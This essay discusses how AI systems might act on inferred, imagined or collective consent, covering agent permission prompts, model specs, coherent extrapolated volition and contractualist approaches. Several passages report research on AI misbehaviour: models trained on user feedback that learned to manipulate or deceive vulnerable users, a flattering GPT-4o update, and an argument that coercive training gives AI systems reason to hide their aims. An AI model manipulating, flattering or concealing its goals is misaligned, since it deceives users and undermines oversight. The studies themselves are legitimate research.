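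Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most asked for approval frequently. Some also had an AI reviewer that approved actions automatically, but users could see little of how it decided and could not control it. The researchers found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, and no way to set browser permissions in its agent mode, which operates a remote browser. Users therefore often had to choose between frequent interruptions and an opaque AI reviewer.

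Frequent permission requests interrupt the user, and her answers may still be unreliable evidence of what she wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to AI agents, followed by a survey of 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They checked less when they trusted the agent or were short of time. The paper concludes that designers should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only show that someone is tired of being asked. It adds that permission to do something does not mean the user intended it, and that refusing one action does not rule out a whole approach. A system that learned its user's wishes from her clicks could make all of these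 mistakes. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem on a small scale, because the same click can express a preference or a lapse of attention.

Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote their own rules about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. Yet a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

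In the ticket calculation, asking prevented every mistake. Suppose instead that Nadia is so used to prompts that she approves half of the purchases she would have refused if she had read the prompts properly. Asking is then worth 18 − 15 − 2 = 1 in the first case, instead of 16. It is still better than buying without asking, but it loses most of its advantage, and each unnecessary prompt makes the next one less useful.

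Her click may also not be adequate consent if she could not tell what she was approving. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of thirty experts and argue that a person "in the loop" provides oversight only if they understand the situation, can intervene in time and have the authority to do so. Someone who sees only an agent's final request may have that authority without understanding the situation.

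### Agents that users help to build

One way to improve an agent's predictions is to let its user correct them. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK for household energy use, which few people have settled views about. Each participant answered a survey about their values, personality and home. A language model turned the answers into a description of the person, which the participant then revised and tested in an interview. Afterwards, the participants and their agents separately answered the same questions about scenarios such as charging an electric car and accepting power interruptions.

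Most participants thought their agents represented them well, and some felt the agents expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. But the agents' answers matched the participants' own only some of the time. The agents were also more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the people they represented, much as other researchers have found with simulated individuals. Fell suggests that taking part can act as an "overtrust engine", because people trust an agent they have helped to shape and stop looking for its mistakes.

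The study does not show that taking part caused the trust, because it had no comparison group of people who received a finished agent. Those people might have trusted it just as much. With only 12 participants, Fell did not attempt statistical tests. He also discusses another possible explanation for the mismatch. If people had no firm view about car charging before the interview, the agent may have helped form the preference it then presented as theirs. A participant who says the agent put it better than she could may be recognising her own view or adopting a new one.

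At first, all the participants preferred an agent that would advise them and act only with their explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more freedom as it earned their trust. If Fell is right, building the agent could lead them to give it that freedom too early.

### Instructions and inferred wishes in two companies' documents

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how they want their models to treat a user's unstated wishes. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, released in January 2026, in which it asks Claude to read instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally", to look for the goals and standards behind those instructions, and to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains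 that OpenAI's models take increasingly consequential actions and need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not cover.

Neither company wants its models to act freely on that judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. In OpenAI's example, a user might on reflection regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help her think, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This is close to Dworkin's objection that an agreement someone would have made is not one she made.

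According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the Spec also states that a preference the model infers from context can never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. The model should not treat a one-off request as a standing preference, and should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred. An agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details change. The idea behind this last rule was already in the previous year's version, in which OpenAI (2025) told its assistant to work out which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate.

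Anthropic reaches a similar position with fewer rules. It accepts that stopping a long task to wait for an answer can take a lot of time, and wants Claude to look for alternatives, such as continuing to work while making its choices clear and reversible. But it advises special caution about destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is usually most likely to be worth the delay just before one. This is the same reasoning as in the ticket calculation, without the numbers.

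The constitution relies directly on an imagined answer in one place, where Anthropic lists as safe behaviour not taking high-stakes actions that the people in charge have prohibited "or would prohibit if asked". An imagined refusal is therefore enough to stop Claude, but this rule doesn't treat imagined approval as permission. The asymmetry makes sense because wrongly holding back usually does less harm than wrongly going ahead. The rule also avoids the main objection to hypothetical consent, because it doesn't use an imagined answer to override a person's actual one.

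The two companies differ more in emphasis than in what they would have a model do. Anthropic asks Claude to care about people's long-term well-being, and says it matters a lot whether a person would endorse relying on Claude on reflection. If a user depends on it for emotional support, Claude can give that support while helping her find other sources. OpenAI's corresponding value is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the October revision widened it. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. The angry email may be one of those obvious examples. A harder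 case would be a user who told her agent last month to stop her from emailing her brother when she was angry, and now angrily tells it to send him an email.

In both documents, the user's instructions also apply only within limits set by the AI company and by the business that built the application. Although OpenAI writes the highest-ranking rules, its *our approach to the model spec* defends this chain of command on the ground that training models instead to decide which instructions deserve obedience would make the company the judge of what is good for society.

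These documents describe the companies' aims. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Systems that change what people approve of

A system rewarded for approval can earn more reward by serving people better or by changing what they approve of. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that common training methods treat preferences as fixed and can therefore reward a system for influencing them. They also compared eight ways of defining success when preferences change.

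An AI system could judge its actions by the preferences the user had at the start. This gives it no reason to change her mind, but ignores anything she later learns. Using her final preferences takes account of what she learns, but rewards the system for giving her preferences that are easy to satisfy. It could use the preferences she would have developed on her own, but someone would have to work out how her life would have gone without the system. It could make only the changes that every version of her would favour, but few changes would pass that test, so it would rarely act. Training it to look only one step ahead removes its incentive to plan changes to her preferences, though it may still change them by accident. Carroll and colleagues found that each of these approaches either allowed some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful.

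Later experiments found such influence in language models. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to win positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate or deceive users when that worked. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else. A developer who checks only average behaviour could therefore miss the manipulation. Simulated users may be easier to fool than people, so the results do not show how often this happens in real products.

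OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and later said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed. In experiments with about 1,600 people, published the same year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that advice from a flattering model made participants surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more. A reward model trained on those ratings would have scored the flattery highly. The flattery was partly responsible for the participants' approval, just as the move abroad was partly responsible for the daughter's approval of her parents' decision.

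Under Anthropic's constitution, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This test is better at detecting deliberate manipulation than flattery, which a model could openly describe as encouragement.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even stable and well-informed preferences would be the wrong target. People often construct preferences as needed from their values and reasons, which matter more. Nadia may care about seeing her mother, about money and about the climate without having a fixed rate at which she would trade one for another. A reward model has to give each flight a single score, which implies that she has such a rate. If she says that two flights are hard to compare, the formula can only represent this as a near 50% chance of choosing either, as though she thought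 them equally good.

In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) adds that people's choices can be misleading because circumstances limit their options, or because they have traded one value off against another that is missing from the data. She also distinguishes "thin" values, which come with little justification, from "thick" ones, which include reasons for holding them. A system that records only that people keep scrolling cannot distinguish enjoyment from compulsion, but one that also records their reasons might.

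Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in that role negotiate the standards. These would resemble the unwritten terms that the worker in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example understood. Getting whole populations to agree on them is a further problem.

These standards would change how an assistant handles the ticket. A good human travel agent does not spend a client's money on a non-refundable ticket without authority, even if she is 90% sure that the client would say yes and the calculation favours buying. If she does, the client can complain without having to prove that he would have refused. But a travel agent who never noticed that her client hates early flights would also be bad at her job. A good assistant would still have to find out what the user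 prefers.

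## Imagined agreement among everyone as a goal for AI

Nadia's agent has to predict what one person would approve of. An AI system powerful enough to reshape the world would affect billions of people who want incompatible things. Some researchers have proposed that it should do what all of them would agree to. Billions of people cannot negotiate with one another, so most of this agreement would have to be imagined.

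### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew. The proposed AI system would similarly work out what everyone would want, but under much larger hypothetical changes to each person.

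1. Build a detailed model of each person's mind.
2. Work out what each would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further alongside everyone else.
3. Look for wishes that these improved people strongly share.
4. Act on the shared wishes and leave everything else alone.

Yudkowsky's later Arbital page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, illustrates the last step. Nearly everyone would want the system to stop a rogue AI from turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The system should therefore stop the rogue AI and let people choose their own toppings.

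Yudkowsky does not think people should treat their friends this way. If Fred has heard the argument about the boxes and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer, because people predict one another badly and are too keen to interfere for someone else's good. Yudkowsky thinks a superhuman AI needs different precautions. The AI's better predictions would remove one of Yudkowsky's worries about friends, but Fred would still lose the final say.

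### Who counts, how far, and who wins

The later page includes everyone now alive, with equal weight. That covers babies and tribes who have never heard of AI, since ignoring powerless people seems unfair. It leaves out animals and the dead, unless the idealised living people would want to take them into account. Yudkowsky's reasons are partly practical. Rivals might all accept "everyone alive" because it is a simple boundary, and the dead cannot withdraw their support. One reader replied that people could argue just as well for including future generations, or for weighting people by their current influence. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of AI researchers, investors and regulators, which could make them less willing to cooperate.

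The proposal also does not settle how far to idealise each person. Different ways of idealising even one person can produce different advisers, and in this proposal the idealised people also influence one another as they mature. In 2004 Yudkowsky answered that programmers need only a good enough starting procedure, because the idealised people could choose a better one. He accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and did not mind as long as people would like living with the result.

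Yudkowsky rejects a simple majority vote as a way to settle disagreements among idealised people. He suggests that a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. He also says the system should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, much as Anthropic lets an imagined refusal stop Claude without treating imagined approval as permission. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the system should stop rather than guess. Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about agreement might not belong in the starting procedure, because a constant need for compromise could stop people from replacing that procedure. He added a note to the essay saying that it was already obsolete.

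Idealised people might also agree on something terrible. In a later page, Yudkowsky imagines that 90% of them would happily own artificial people as slaves. He suggests giving the idealised versions of the system's builders a yes-or-no vote on the outcome. If they said no, the system would start again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's welfare if it had the power. If they rejected that outcome too, the system would shut down. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives the builders a veto that nobody else has.

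### Cederborg's objection

The later page also suggests settling conflicts with a method that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for a person torn between moral theories. Delegates in an imaginary parliament bargain as though a randomly chosen delegate would decide everything if they failed to agree. The lottery is never held, but the prospect of it should make a majority take minorities seriously. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows that the method also rewards people who want to hurt others.

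Suppose there are 100 people. Ninety-nine want the same good future, which each of them values at 1. The other is a fanatic who wants to torture them all, which each of them values at −1,000. A future with neither is worth 0. If there is no deal, the lottery gives each ordinary person an expected value of

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

Their delegates will therefore accept anything better than −9.01. Suppose the fanatic would rather be certain of a milder punishment, which the others value at −5, than have a 1% chance of the full one. All 100 delegates will then vote for the milder punishment, although 99 of the people they represent wanted no punishment.

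If the fanatic had wanted something less cruel, worth −100 to each victim, the lottery would have been worth −0.01 to each of them, and they would have refused to accept −5. So he gets more by wanting something worse. The method starts from his real wishes, so he is not bluffing.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on the Arbital page. He used the milder case, in which the 99 would still give up their whole good future to avoid the lottery, because 0 is better than −0.01. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to carry out the proposal. The page had already said that the proposal was far too difficult for a first advanced AI, which should do limited tasks instead. In the note he went further and said it probably wasn't a good thing for people of ordinary human intelligence to attempt, even with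 a long time to think.

Other ways of combining wishes have their own problems. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers removing the lottery and letting the majority win. If 51% of people then had a mild preference for hurting the other 49%, the system would do it. In ordinary politics, such a majority would usually hold back because persecuting half the population is difficult and dangerous, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove the danger.

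The system could instead rescale each person's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 across the options, then add up everyone's scores. This gives enormous power to someone who cares about exactly one outcome. If he scores one of n options 1 and the rest 0, the standard deviation of his scores is about 1/√n, so rescaling increases his favourite's lead from 1 to about √n. With 10²⁴ possible futures, that lead is a trillion. Someone who likes half the futures and dislikes the other half has a gap of only 2 between them after rescaling. Eight billion such people have a combined gap of 16 billion, so the person with one favourite outvotes them all.

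Another option is to allow only changes that make nobody worse off by their own standards. Cederborg thinks no action would pass this test in a population of billions, because somebody will object to anything, including doing nothing. One reply is that the others could compensate whoever objects. A fanatic who wants both cake and other people's suffering might accept enough cake in place of the suffering. But he might think it so wrong for a powerful AI to leave heretics unpunished that no amount of cake would make up for it. Idealising him might change his mind, but the test fails if even one person still objects.

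Cederborg would have the system ignore any wish about a person unless the wish expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of the system considering it. This rule excludes the wish of the fanatic who simply wants her to suffer. It is less clear whether the rule excludes his wish if he sincerely believes that suffering will save her soul, since someone has to decide whether that counts as concern for her well-being.

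Cederborg concludes that any AI that does what a group wants is dangerous to the individuals in it. This is partly a matter of definition, since he would not describe a system with his protective rule as doing what a group wants. But a group can agree to protect each of its members, as many constitutions do. A more practical reply is that companies are mostly training AI systems to follow instructions, so they may never build one that does what a group wants. Cederborg answers that people could still use an obedient AI to build such a system later. Yudkowsky's page recommends roughly that order.

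### Turning objections into arguments a computer can compare

The fanatic gains power because the imaginary parliament counts every wish. Under Scanlon's test, his desire to see others suffer would give him only a weak objection to leaving them alone, while their objection to torture would be very strong. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues have turned this kind of comparison into formal rules for household robots.

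In one example, a robot must decide whether to tell a man's partner that he has secretly smoked a cigarette. The robot needs a list of the people affected and the values at stake, here privacy and autonomy. It needs a score for how much the information matters to each person under each value, and a threshold below which a concern does not count. It also needs the facts and rules for turning them into objections. One rule lets a person object if someone reveals sensitive information about him, and another removes the objection if he has consented.

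The information would serve the autonomy of the smoker's partner by helping her make better choices. Her autonomy scores 2 and the smoker's privacy scores 3, so both reach the threshold of 2. The robot compares the two objections, finds that the smoker's is stronger and keeps quiet. If her autonomy scored 4, it would tell her.

The calculation is easy to check, but it depends almost entirely on those scores. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect designers to set them or a system to infer them from context, and admit that people could exaggerate their own scores to win. The framework also includes only the concerns its designers put in, so health plays no part in the robot's decision until someone adds it. Personal scores also fit awkwardly with Scanlon's theory, since he wants objections that anyone in the same position could make. An unusually secretive smoker would have a stronger objection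 than an ordinary smoker under this framework, but perhaps not under Scanlon's theory.

### When people imagine a bargain

People also seem to imagine agreements when they make moral judgments, which psychologists call virtual bargaining. *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014) defines it as choosing what people would agree to do if they could bargain openly. The researchers tested the idea with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both do better if they cooperate. Participants' choices fitted virtual bargaining well but not game theory's standard prediction.

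*Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes later experiments on judgements of right and wrong, by Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. In these, a stranger offers someone money, such as $1 million, to alter a neighbour's property without permission, for example by painting the neighbour's house blue. Many participants thought it acceptable to take the money, but their answers depended on whether it was enough to compensate the neighbour. A model based on what the two neighbours would agree to explained the main patterns in the answers, while models based on fixed rules or on adding up benefits did not.

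Participants were also less willing to break the rule if the neighbour was unreasonable and unlikely to agree. A test based on what reasonable people would accept would still allow breaking it, because a reasonable neighbour would take a large share of $1 million for a coat of paint. The participants therefore seem to have given some weight to what this particular neighbour would say.

### Agreement on a budget

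In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine, Franklin and colleagues apply this research to AI. They treat an ideal bargain among everyone affected as the standard, but accept that working it out usually takes too much time or too many resources. They therefore argue that an AI system should use whichever method needs the fewest resources while being accurate enough for the case, such as applying a familiar rule, simulating a negotiation or involving the actual people.

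One proposed formula measures the value of an arrangement by the product of everyone's gains, as in Nash's bargaining solution. The system then chooses the method with the highest expected product minus the method's cost.

Suppose a decision affects two people. A standard rule would give them gains whose product is 9, at no cost. Simulating a bargain between them would raise the expected product to 16 at a cost of 2, and consulting them would raise it to 18 at a cost of 10. Subtracting the costs leaves 9, 14 and 8, so the system should simulate the bargain. If each person's gains were ten times as large, the products would be a hundred times as large. With the same costs, the results would be 900, 1,598 and 1,790, so the system should consult them.

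The formula has a technical flaw. If we measure the same gains and costs in units a tenth of the size, the products become a hundred times as large but the costs only ten times as large. The results are then 900, 1,580 and 1,700, so the system should consult people simply because we changed the units. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to state the idea, and a better one would need to avoid this flaw.

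Researchers tested four AI models on 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In one, the agent has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it cannot reach. In half the stories, breaking the rule would help everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the others, it would do more harm and benefit only the rule-breaker. Models told to follow rules did well on the second kind but poorly on the first. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both, but used the most computing. Those told to choose between the two methods fell in between.

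The near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the simulated people's answers were right. No real collaborator said whether the agent could open the file. The researchers decided which answers were correct by asking what would benefit everyone, and they told the models to use the same test when simulating a bargain.

Under the instructions, the models also had to imagine what each person would accept "if they were actually consulted", and to ignore earlier assumptions about rights. But the collaborator might say yes if asked and still object to the agent opening the file without asking, like Pallikkathayil's colleague with his book.

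### Contracts with AI systems

In all these proposals, AI systems carry out an agreement among people. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that AI systems should also be parties to the agreement. She thinks training an AI system to share human values under threat of modification or deletion gives it a reason to hide its real aims. She also expects that people will not be able to keep control of systems that become faster and more intelligent than people. She proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" in which people and AI systems cooperate because both benefit.

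An agreement between developers and an AI system is closer to Gauthier's bargaining theory than to Yudkowsky's proposal, since each side needs its own reasons to keep it. The agreement therefore depends on what each side could do without it. If developers can delete the system at will, it may be accepting under duress, and the same applies to the developers if the system can overpower them.

Developers also shape an AI system's preferences, so they could train it to accept almost any terms. Its agreement would then be poor evidence that the terms were fair. And if each copy of an AI system counted as a separate party, a company could gain influence by running more copies.

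### Asking people

Researchers can also ask real people how AI systems should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers found two groups with different opinions, but high agreement on most statements.

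The organisers ranked the statements by multiplying the estimated shares of each group that agreed. A statement with support from 90% of one group and 40% of the other would score 0.36, while one with support from 65% of both would score 0.42. As in Nash's solution, strong support from one group does not easily make up for weak support from the other.

They then trained one model on the public's rules and another on rules that Anthropic had written. The two sets of rules shared about half their ideas. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and the two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

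Researchers can usually use a random sample of 1,000 people to estimate the share of a population that agrees with a rule to within about three percentage points. These participants were not a purely random sample, but they probably gave a fair picture of American opinion. They could not show what people in other countries think, although many people there use the same chatbots. They also could not consent for other Americans, just as a community cannot consent for its members to an emergency trial. An elected legislature can make rules for people who disagree with it, but its authority comes largely from their right to vote, and people left out of a survey have no vote in it.

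Voting on a list of statements also gives people little chance to change their minds. In a citizens' assembly, a representative group discusses a question at length, often with help from experts, and recommends a policy. By the end, its members may think differently from the wider public. Their conclusions are evidence of what other people would think after a similar discussion, so an assembly is a modest test of idealised consent. Unlike Yudkowsky's idealised people, the members actually go through the process, and organisers can repeat it with a new group to see whether the answer changes.

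Some researchers have combined prediction with consultation. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported experiments in which small groups in the UK gave their opinions on political questions. An AI system predicted how each member would rank possible group statements and offered the ones it expected to win the most support. The members preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They could criticise a statement and ask for changes, so a wrong prediction did not bind them.

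Yudkowsky considered a much smaller check, in which one person, a "Last Judge", would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. That person would answer for billions of others, including babies, whom Yudkowsky's proposal counts equally. A citizens' assembly cannot ask a baby what she wants either, but its members can discuss what she will need. Nobody can check an AI system's prediction of what she would want as a wise adult who had grown up alongside everyone else.
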